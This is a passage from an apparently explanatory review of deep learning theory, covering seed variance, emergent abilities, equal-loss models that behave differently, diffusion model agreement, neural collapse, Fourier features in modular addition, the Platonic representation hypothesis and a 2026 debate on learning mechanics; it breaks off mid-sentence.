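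The problem also appeared in medical models. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence from a model for skin conditions was weaker, because sampling noise could explain most of the variation between seeds in its accuracy on some skin types.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data encourage. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. Any model that fits such images well will tend to use the ink, so models trained from different seeds should all fail in the same way on unmarked skin. Because this failure is universal, comparing seeds won't reveal it.

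Some of the difference in test error between seeds can come from which examples the test set happens to contain, rather than from the quality of the networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but with an unlimited test set it would have been only about 0.21 points. For the larger model, whose fine-tuning was unstable, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points.

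### Abilities that only some runs acquire

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed.

Such a split can make progress look sudden. If 30% of runs score 95% and the others score 5%, the average is 32%, a score that no run gets. As models grow, the share of successful runs rises gradually, and so does the average. But someone who trains one model of each size sees a jump at the first size where the run happens to succeed. Zhao and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring explained the split, as other researchers had argued for such jumps, by replacing accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer.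 The runs still formed two groups.

They found the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored about 25% (the level of guessing) or higher. Across seeds, the distribution of loss on the exam questions also had more than one peak, while the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak.

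Larger models were more reliable in this experiment. With the same mixture, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format. But size doesn't always make runs more alike. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a shortcut based on word order. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules. Networks with six layers applied a rule more consistently, but different seeds learned different rules, so most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

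Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the source of the randomness in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They tested ten seeds of each size throughout training on a prompt that requires copying an earlier pattern. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds of each size did, but at different points in training. They then took the last checkpoint before the ability appeared and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint, which recovered most of the ability. The timing therefore seems to depend on when a small set of heads learns where to attend.

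Models trained from different seeds can have similar accuracy but answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of the same Pythia models on two sets of science questions. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss had spiked. But agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's κ, was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. These models are small and often wrong, so some of the disagreement probably comes from both models guessing.

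Few researchers can afford to train large models many times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three seeds at 3 billion parameters. Their average scores over a range of tasks differed by at most 0.5 points, and their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, differed by up to 1.6 points. These differences are much smaller than those among the BERT runs, but three seeds could easily fail to show that one run in ten lacks some ability.

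### Equal loss from different training

Differences between seeds are accidental, but choices made by engineers can also change behavior without changing the loss. The cleanest test comes from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, who generated artificial text from a known grammar so that they could calculate its entropy, 3.196 nats. They trained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in missing tokens. A simple classifier then had to identify hidden grammatical symbols from the transformers' internal representations:

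| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training added an objective meant to worsen performance on later tasks without raising the loss. By Pinsker's inequality, both transformers' predictions were within about 0.07 of the truth on average. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities. It had the lowest possible loss and the lowest scores, so models with equal outputs can have quite different representations.

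Adversarial training shows only that such differences are possible, but they also arose without it. On the grammar data, larger models did up to 6.9 points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The better models were in flatter parts of the loss surface. On a third task, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues was 8.0 after ordinary training and 19.3 after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues proved that once the loss has reached its minimum, the noise in stochastic gradient descent moves the weights toward flatter solutions. This could explain why accuracy kept rising after the loss stopped falling. But the theorem requires an exact minimum, and the loss of models trained on real text does not get that close to the entropy.

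Experiments on real text are less controlled but agree with this. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of the same family and size, trained on the same amount of data, that differ only in weight decay. A lower pretraining loss usually led to better results on later tasks. But in three of the five groups of models, some models with a lower loss did worse than models with a higher loss.

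In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more computation per token were more accurate on reasoning tasks. Most leading models now have this design, so an engineer who compared designs by loss alone could choose one that reasons worse.

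Architectures also differ in how well they recall earlier text. A fixed-state model such as Mamba must store everything it has read in a memory of constant size. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) notes that models with only fixed-state layers recall poorly despite their competitive loss, so large models combine these layers with attention.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested recall by giving models a list of paired items and asking for the partner of one item. Transformers and a fixed-state model called Based succeeded fully, Mamba came close, and two other fixed-state designs, H3 and Hyena, failed. The models were not matched for loss, but interventions on their internal states suggested why their recall differed. Transformers and Based stored each pair as they read it, while the others seemed to work out the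 association only at the end. Mamba and a transformer can therefore lie on the same curve relating one loss to another and still differ in recall, presumably because few tokens in ordinary text depend on it.

### When loss predicts performance well

In many comparisons, the loss predicts performance very well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers models of several sizes and several strategies for training on limited data. All of them fell on the same curve when average accuracy on five benchmarks was plotted against validation loss.

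For harder benchmarks, on which small models score near chance, the paper used the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and these results also formed a single curve. Both measures average over many questions, so a model that had lost one rare ability would stay on the curve. The result shows that none of these strategies traded general ability for a lower loss, but two models at the same point on the curve may still answer different questions correctly.

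The relation also depends on the text used to measure the loss. In the first stage of training described in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), scores on other tasks rose as the loss fell. In the second stage, which used a different mixture of data, lower final training losses accompanied worse scores. The report suggests that the new mixture did not match the tasks. Only about 10% of it was code, for instance, so a model could fit the mixture better overall while getting worse at code.

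Some behavior is also similar across architectures. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares a transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network), each trained with the same six seeds on the same text in the same order, and reports that they passed through consistent phases. Like the agreement between networks of different widths, this similarity involves patterns that are common in the data.

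### Why diffusion models agree

The strongest evidence that different networks can behave alike comes from diffusion models. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained seven kinds of diffusion model on CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks and transformers. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 samples of noise and compared the resulting images with a copy-detection tool. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the image pairs counted as near copies.

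In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on non-overlapping parts of a dataset. When each part had enough images, the networks learned nearly the same function and generated images that were not in either part.

The training objective explains much of this agreement. The network learns to estimate an original image x₀ from a noisy copy x by minimizing the squared error. The unique best estimate is the average of all the originals that could have produced x, E[x₀ | x]. Because the noise has positive density everywhere, training covers the kinds of noisy images that occur during generation. If generation adds no further randomness, two networks that have learned this function must turn the same starting noise into the same image.

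Zhang and colleagues found little agreement between generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that learns to produce images a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Rotating the Gaussian noise that a GAN takes as input doesn't change the distribution of its images. The objective therefore doesn't determine which noise should produce which image, and two equally good GANs can pair them differently.

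Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that the mean and covariance of the training images already predict much of the output. If the denoiser is linear, it turns the noise into an image separately along each principal direction of the data:

image component = √(λ/(λ + σ²)) × noise component,

where both components are measured from the mean, λ is the variance of the data in that direction and σ is the standard deviation of the starting noise. With λ = 4 and σ = 100, a noise component of 100 gives an image component of 2. A noise sample one standard deviation above the mean thus becomes an image one standard deviation above the mean.

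Two large random samples of faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so the linear prediction is almost the same for both. Networks trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces generated images that resembled this prediction and one another. When Wang and colleagues instead split the data so that the means or variances differed along a principal direction, the networks agreed much less. The theory also predicts that separately trained models need more data to agree on directions with little variance, which contain fine detail.

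The diffusion models agree because their objective determines the answer for the inputs on which researchers compare them. MNLI didn't determine the answer for McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences, since models could fit MNLI with or without the shortcut. If this explanation is right, diffusion models should also disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggests that they do. When they used trained models to fill in missing parts of images, convolutional networks still agreed with one another and transformers with one another, but agreement between the two kinds dropped notably. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the procedure may give the networks noisy images unlike those in training. Another possible cause is that the procedure uses the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, and two functions can have nearly equal values but quite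 different derivatives.

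## Universality results about learned features

Some universality results concern hidden representations directly, but they vary widely in how much they determine. For image classifiers, one result gives the angles between classes but not what distinguishes them. For modular addition, a theorem gives the shape of every unit's weights.

### Neural collapse

An image classifier usually ends with a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a vector of activations h, and the last layer gives each class c the score w_c · h + b_c. Engineers often keep training after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the cross-entropy loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that four things happen in this phase:

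- The activations of all the training images in a class converge to one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common center, approach equal lengths and equal angles.
- Each weight vector w_c lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network comes to choose whichever class mean is nearest to h.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1). Two means point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and C form a simplex in general. The limiting angle is 96.4° for 10 classes and 90.06° for 1,000. This is the largest angle that C vectors can all make with one another, because if C unit vectors have the same pairwise cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q, which can't be negative.

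Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three convolutional designs on seven datasets whose classes were equal in size, and saw the same trend throughout. Test accuracy also usually rose during this phase, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but two of the three designs lost accuracy on ImageNet.

A simple model explains why the simplex is a good arrangement. Suppose the last layer receives a class mean plus a little Gaussian noise, and a designer can place the C means anywhere within distance 1 of the origin. When the noise is very small, nearly all errors come from confusing the closest pair of means, so the designer should move that pair as far apart as possible. The squared distance between means, averaged over pairs, is at most 2C/(C − 1), and the closest pair can't be farther apart than the average. Only a simplex reaches the limit for every pair. Papyan and colleagues proved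 that the simplex is the optimal design, unique up to rotation and reflection. But they assumed that the activations had nearly collapsed already and did not prove that training produces the simplex.

Later proofs cover the collapse itself by treating each training image's activations as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any activations. The loss is lowest at the collapsed simplex when it includes a penalty on large activations and weights, every class has the same number of images, and the activations have enough dimensions.

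This model leaves out the images and keeps only their labels. The loss treats all wrong labels alike, so exchanging two classes doesn't change the problem, and the geometry is the same whatever the classes are. The angle between the mean features of cats and dogs equals the angle between those of cats and trucks, and a network that memorizes random labels should arrive at the same simplex. We can therefore learn almost nothing from neural collapse about which features the earlier layers use to sort the images.

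Neural collapse doesn't carry over directly to language models. A simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and its representations have roughly a thousand dimensions. Tokens also differ greatly in frequency, and nobody can train a model to predict every next token correctly. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalized hypothesis in which classes are spread as far apart as possible over a sphere, rather than at equal angles.

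### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p = 12 and 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer trained on this task and found that it represents the numbers as angles and adds them.

Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle in steps of 72°. The angles for 3 and 4 are 216° and 288°, and their sum is 504°, a full turn plus the 144° that belongs to 2. The network can then score each candidate c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/5), where the frequency k is the number of times the sequence winds around the circle:

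| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but two wrong candidates score fairly close to it. Adding the scores from both frequencies leaves all the wrong candidates equally far below the right answer. The sum helps more when p is larger. With p = 71, the best wrong candidate scores 0.996 on a single frequency, against 1 for the right answer, while the sum over all 35 frequencies is 35 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other candidate.

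To add angles, the network has to multiply, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. A unit that squares its input provides the products, since (cos α + cos β)² contains 2 cos α cos β.

### Why training prefers Fourier features

Other sets of weights also solve the task perfectly. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that maximizing the network's margin is enough to single out the Fourier solution. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer, on the example where this gap is smallest, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that when training minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the weights, the margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible value as the penalty shrinks to zero.

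The networks in the proof have one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units. Each unit has input weights u for a and v for b, and output weights w. The argument runs as follows:

1. Replace the worst example by the average over all p² examples, and the best wrong score by the average wrong score. The average margin is then a sum of separate contributions from the units.
2. Write each unit's weights as a sum of waves. Its contribution is proportional to Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in u. Because each term multiplies three strengths, concentrating them pays. Splitting a unit's weights equally between two frequencies divides each strength by √2 and leaves only 71% of the contribution. The best units therefore use a single frequency.
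3. Combine such units so that all examples are equally hard and all wrong answers tie, as in the last column of the table. The average margin then equals the true margin, so this network is optimal for both.

So in every network with the largest margin, each active unit's weights are cosines of a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears. The theorem does not determine how many units share a frequency and only partly determines the phases of the cosines.

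This is the clearest case in which theory predicts the learned feature itself, but it depends on several convenient features of the setup. The task has an exact symmetry that makes all examples equally hard, and the training set contains every possible input. The squaring activation suits a task that needs products. The penalty sums the cubes of the units' weight norms, whereas ordinary weight decay sums their squares. The theorem describes the best solution but doesn't prove that gradient descent finds it.

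Experiments suggest that some of these conditions can be relaxed. In Morwani and colleagues' trained networks with squaring units and the special penalty, nearly all the power in each unit's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU units and an ordinary penalty, around 90% was. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) addresses the missing dynamics with a theory in which a network with squaring units learns its Fourier features one at a time. According to the paper, there is still no precise explanation of how such features emerge in general.

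The same method works for targets that are the product of k out of n coordinates, each +1 or −1. Kernel methods need many examples to learn these targets. With units that raise their input to the k-th power, the margin is largest only when every active unit ignores the irrelevant coordinates and gives the k relevant ones weights of equal size. Here too the task determines the feature, and deriving it requires knowing the task's structure.

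### Clocks, pizzas and a shared algorithm

Changing the architecture can change how a network combines the two inputs, a and b. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second mechanism, which they called the pizza to distinguish it from Nanda's clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both mechanisms as placing a and b on a circle. After the attention layer, the clock represents the point at the sum of the two angles, while the pizza represents only the midpoint between the two points. Transformers with learned attention tend toward the clock and those with constant attention toward the pizza, but both can occur in one network.

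The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, needs more than one frequency to handle every input. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, at 87% of the radius, and the later layers can use this to compute the sum, 4. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the dial, which has no direction, so another frequency has to supply the answer. Two networks can therefore be correct on every input while relying on different frequencies for a particular one.

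McCracken and colleagues argue that both mechanisms implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem finds a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A unit with frequency 11 and p = 66 sorts answers similarly, because its cosine depends only on the remainder after division by 6. If p = 67, which is prime, there are no such exact groups. The unit instead responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its cosine wave, and most strongly to those in the middle of the set. Each frequency rules out some answers, and the correct answer is the only one consistent with all the frequencies.

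McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network adds up m randomly chosen frequencies, an m proportional to ln p is enough to make a good margin likely. By their formula, 10 frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin above m/2 when p = 59, and 21 frequencies give the same guarantee when p is a hundred times larger.

In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used about p/2 frequencies, as Morwani and colleagues' theorem predicts. Networks with a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer used only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The prediction that all frequencies appear therefore fails outside the theorem's assumptions. The prediction that each unit uses a single frequency holds more widely, at least in the first layer. They could usually replace those first-layer units with fitted waves without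 losing accuracy, but later layers of transformers needed more complicated functions.

The evidence for a shared algorithm is good, but the algorithm is universal partly because its description omits what varies between networks, such as which frequencies they use and whether they use the clock or pizza version. Someone editing a particular network would need those details. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition, and they conjecture that their result extends to other group operations, such as composing permutations.

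### Equal outputs and linear maps

Identifiability theorems replace knowledge of the task with an assumption about outputs. Language models and most classifiers compute probabilities as

p(y|x) ∝ e^(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the representation of the input in the last layer, with M dimensions, and g(y) is a vector for the token or class y. Comparing y with a fixed reference token y₀ gives

ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

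If M tokens have linearly independent vectors g(y) − g(y₀), these M equations determine f(x) from the probabilities. A second model with the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides, so its representation f'(x) must satisfy f(x) = A f'(x), with the same matrix A for all inputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the independence condition is easy to meet when there are far more tokens than dimensions.

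The theorem implies that if a linear formula can compute some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from one model's last layer, another linear formula can compute it from the other's. It doesn't determine what single units respond to, because A can mix them, or which inputs lie close together, because A can stretch some directions and shrink others. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers or the lookup table of the previous section, which doesn't have the form above.

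The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, though, and two trained models never have them. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities are not enough, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their representations.

Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.9999 for some image. The first gives "dog" 0.00009 and "truck" 0.00001, and the second swaps these two values. The divergence between the models is only 0.00018 nats. But the representation depends on logarithms, and ln p(dog) − ln p(truck) is 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second, so "cat" lies on the dog side in the first and on the truck side in the second. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that differ in this way for many classes. As they lengthened the vectors g(y), the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001,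 while the average correlation between the best-matched directions of the two representations stayed at about 0.001 or less, compared with the 1 it would have been if a linear map related the representations.

Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional last layers showed something similar. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into a ring, where each class has only two neighbors. In a simplex, a rotation or reflection can exchange any two corners, so this particular difference would disappear.

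Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a distance between models that does bound the difference between their representations. It compares log-probabilities for unlikely classes as well as likely ones. The bound is 2M times the distance, where M is the number of representation dimensions, and it is informative only when it is below 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the distance must therefore be less than 0.0005. On a small artificial task, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, which is consistent with the agreement between wide networks in the mean-field setting.

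### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some train on images and others on text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and tested it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the 10 nearest pictures in a vision model's representation and the 10 captions nearest to its caption in a language model's, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models.

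The overlap was small in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.5% for one pair of models in this setup, compared with about 1% by chance.

The apparent trend also depends on the similarity measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models look more similar without being so. Many measures, including the widely used centered kernel alignment (CKA), give unrelated representations a positive score that grows with their width relative to the number of inputs. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers.

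Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer matched their text, and repeating the analysis many times. They set τ to the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is then (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the raw score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with τ = 0.25 becomes 0.07.

Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between the pair's similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by linear CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities among inputs. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbors. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbors, but not in how far apart the inputs are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian"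 hypothesis of shared neighborhoods, which they present as a refinement of the original.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the important distinction is between connections and distances, rather than between local and global structure. It links all the inputs into a single tree of the smallest total length and compares which links two models share. This agreement also grew with ability after calibration, but it weakened when the links' lengths also had to match. However, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and these make up at least half of its links, so the measure is less global than its name suggests.

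The number of inputs matters even more. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbors among 15 million pairs instead of 1,024, the overlap of the 10 nearest fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, still far above chance. Agreement between two vision models or between two language models did not fall like this. With more candidates, a vision model might match an image of a car to images of cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to captions about the same make. The overlap was stable only when the number of neighbors was set to 1% of the collection. Image and text models thus seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. The 10 nearest of 1,024 are also about 1%, so what Gröger and colleagues call local may be fairly coarse.

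### A proof for linear networks

Complete convergence occurs in one theoretical model. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a theorem that first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). The theorem applies to two networks, each a product of trainable matrices between two fixed, invertible matrices. The networks can differ in width, depth and fixed matrices, and their training data can differ by an invertible linear transformation. After training, every layer of one network has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale.

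Networks can fit the data equally well without being aligned. Suppose a layer in one network represents an input as (x₁, x₂). Another network could use (10x₁, x₂/10) and undo the change in its next layer, giving identical outputs. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the first network are perpendicular, but the corresponding vectors in the second, (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), are almost parallel. The identifiability theorem leaves the same freedom in the matrix A, and most solutions with the lowest loss are not aligned.

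Stochastic gradient descent removes the freedom because its finite, noisy steps act approximately like a penalty on the size of the gradients,

E[ℓ] + η E[‖∇ℓ‖²],

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Stretching a direction in one layer makes some gradients smaller and others larger, and one balance between them minimizes the total. That balance turns out not to depend on the fixed matrices or on the form of the input. The theorem describes the minimum of this modified loss for very small η, and doesn't prove that training reaches it.

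The result gives a cause for convergence that Huh and colleagues had not considered. They suggested that convergence comes from larger capacity, a preference for simple functions and training on many tasks. Here, all the solutions compute the same function, and only the training algorithm determines which one is reached. The shared content is modest, since the middle layers of these networks only rotate their inputs.

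According to Ziyin and Chuang, weight decay breaks the alignment because it favors a different balance between layers. The edge of stability also breaks it when the aligned solution is too sharp for the learning rate. Both are common in language-model training. Alignment also fails if the networks receive different information, if their labels take different forms, or if training stops at a saddle point. With infinitely small steps, the gradient penalty vanishes and the result depends on the initial weights. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, for linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their inputs, the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs.

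## The dispute over what a theory of averages can explain

Theorems that determine what a network learns, like the one for modular addition, are rare. Most of the other results concern averages over many weights, neurons or inputs. Researchers disagree about how much such averages can explain about a network, and much of the argument in 2026 was about a single position paper.

### The case for a learning mechanics

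Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging. They expect it to be a mechanics that describes how training moves a network through the space of possible weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. It would mainly predict coarse aggregate statistics, with average-case accuracy taking priority over rigorous worst-case bounds.

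They cite five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, infinite limits, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and universal phenomena. They argue from universality that behavior shared by many different systems must depend mainly on what the systems have in common, so it can be described more simply than any one system can. They suggest the common element may be the data. For example, many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages.

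*Thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic reply by a researcher in the field, separates two meanings of universality. In the first, the same law governs different cases, as when apples fall at the same rate in New York and Paris. In the second, differences in detail stop affecting the result at large size, which is why large random matrices with different kinds of entries have the same spectrum. The distinction matters for predicting when networks will agree. Two networks that agree because they learned from similar text may stop agreeing when one of them gets different text. If they agree because the details stop mattering at large size, the text may not matter, but the networks have to stay large and their parts only weakly dependent.

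Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory to explain what a network's features mean. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. They leave the question of meaning to mechanistic interpretability and offer to test that field's assumptions. Its researchers often assume, for instance, that features correspond to directions in activation space and that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold, but it would first need a precise definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list among their ten open problems.

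### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists believe practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, after the way a computer simulates a fluid by dividing space and time into small steps. Gradient descent on the loss x²/2 is a simple example. Starting from x = 1, ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1 reach 0.349, and a hundred steps with a rate of 0.01 reach 0.366. Continuous descent over the same total time reaches 0.368. Smaller steps take more computation and give a closer approximation, and the hypothesis extends this trade-off to width, depth and possibly batch and dataset size.

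If the hypothesis is right, finite size typically makes a network perform worse but saves data, time, memory and computation. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be falsified if someone found a general benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way.

Two apparent counterexamples don't meet this condition. The first is that finite width helps under the 1/√n scaling, because finite networks learn features and infinite ones do not. Infinitely wide networks do learn features under µP, so feature learning doesn't require finite width. The second is that large learning rates can steer training toward flatter regions, which sometimes improves generalization. The central flow, a continuous process with an explicit penalty on curvature, follows nearly the same path as training with these learning rates.

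Neurons that specialize are a harder case. *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob's post about the theorem with Hänni, describes circuits that depend on one or a few neurons, with no redundancy, as genuinely new compared with infinite-width limits. If specialization gave finite networks a general advantage that no infinite network could match, the hypothesis would be false. For their idealized learner, the theorem limits this advantage to a polynomial factor, which can still be large. A learner that needs d examples and one that needs d³ both count as polynomial, but for d = 100 the second needs 10,000 times as many examples.

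The hypothesis is very hard to falsify, because someone would have to rule out every other way of getting the benefit. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise. The hypothesis also concerns performance, so it could be true even if finite networks differed from their limit on rare inputs, just as a coarse weather simulation can get a region's average rainfall right and still miss a storm.

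### A skeptical review and a partial retraction

*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response by the LessWrong user LawrenceC, found the case that some theory will exist stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. According to LawrenceC, researchers had mostly used learning mechanics to explain phenomena after the fact. LawrenceC considered µP the notable exception, but thought engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a toy model. LawrenceC also objected to the theory's limited ambition, which left "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone audit one.

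Part of this pessimism comes from an experiment that LawrenceC recounts in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026). In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on random labels, and one network learned 95.2% of the labels in its ImageNet training set. When trained on the true labels, the same kind of network generalizes well to new images. An explanation of generalization that refers only to the network and the training algorithm makes the same prediction in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. A universality result that holds for all data has the same limitation.

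One commenter on the review took the weak connection between theory and leading models as evidence that the missing complexity is in the data. The commenter also compared networks to materials. Almost all gases behave alike, but the strength of a piece of metal can depend on the sample. The comparison is useful for safety because a part tends to break at its worst flaw, which may be hard to predict from the average one.

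LawrenceC replied that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that data matter, and saw no reason to assume that a theory of data would be more useful. LawrenceC also argued that toy models of superposition had achieved more than all of deep learning theory, because they led to the sparse autoencoders that at least one leading AI company uses in production. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from them.

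Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC withdrew part of the criticism. LawrenceC had remembered µP as the work of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but learned from further reading that Yang had built on a Google Brain group's work on how signals pass through very wide untrained networks. Together with the mean-field theory of two-layer networks and Tensor Programs, that work formed a tradition that had progressed cumulatively and made falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. But LawrenceC still considered it "far from established" that a theory could explain why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns.

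The concession is fair, but Vyas and colleagues' comparison of trained networks supports it better than µP does, because there are doubts about why learning rates transfer.

In the comments on the retraction, a reader who had studied µP doubted that it could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, since it only keeps the sizes of activations stable. LawrenceC agreed that µP itself is not relevant to safety, except that it might discourage people from using the NTK as a toy model. LawrenceC had mentioned it only to rebut the claim that theory has no practical successes. If this line of work matters for safety, it will be because the limit behind µP helps researchers understand what trained networks compute.

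### Averages as constraints on mechanisms

Between these positions is the view that averages can narrow down the possible mechanisms, and interpretability can find out which one a network uses. A regularity that Simon and colleagues call the neural feature ansatz shows how this might work. If W contains the first-layer weights of a trained network, then approximately

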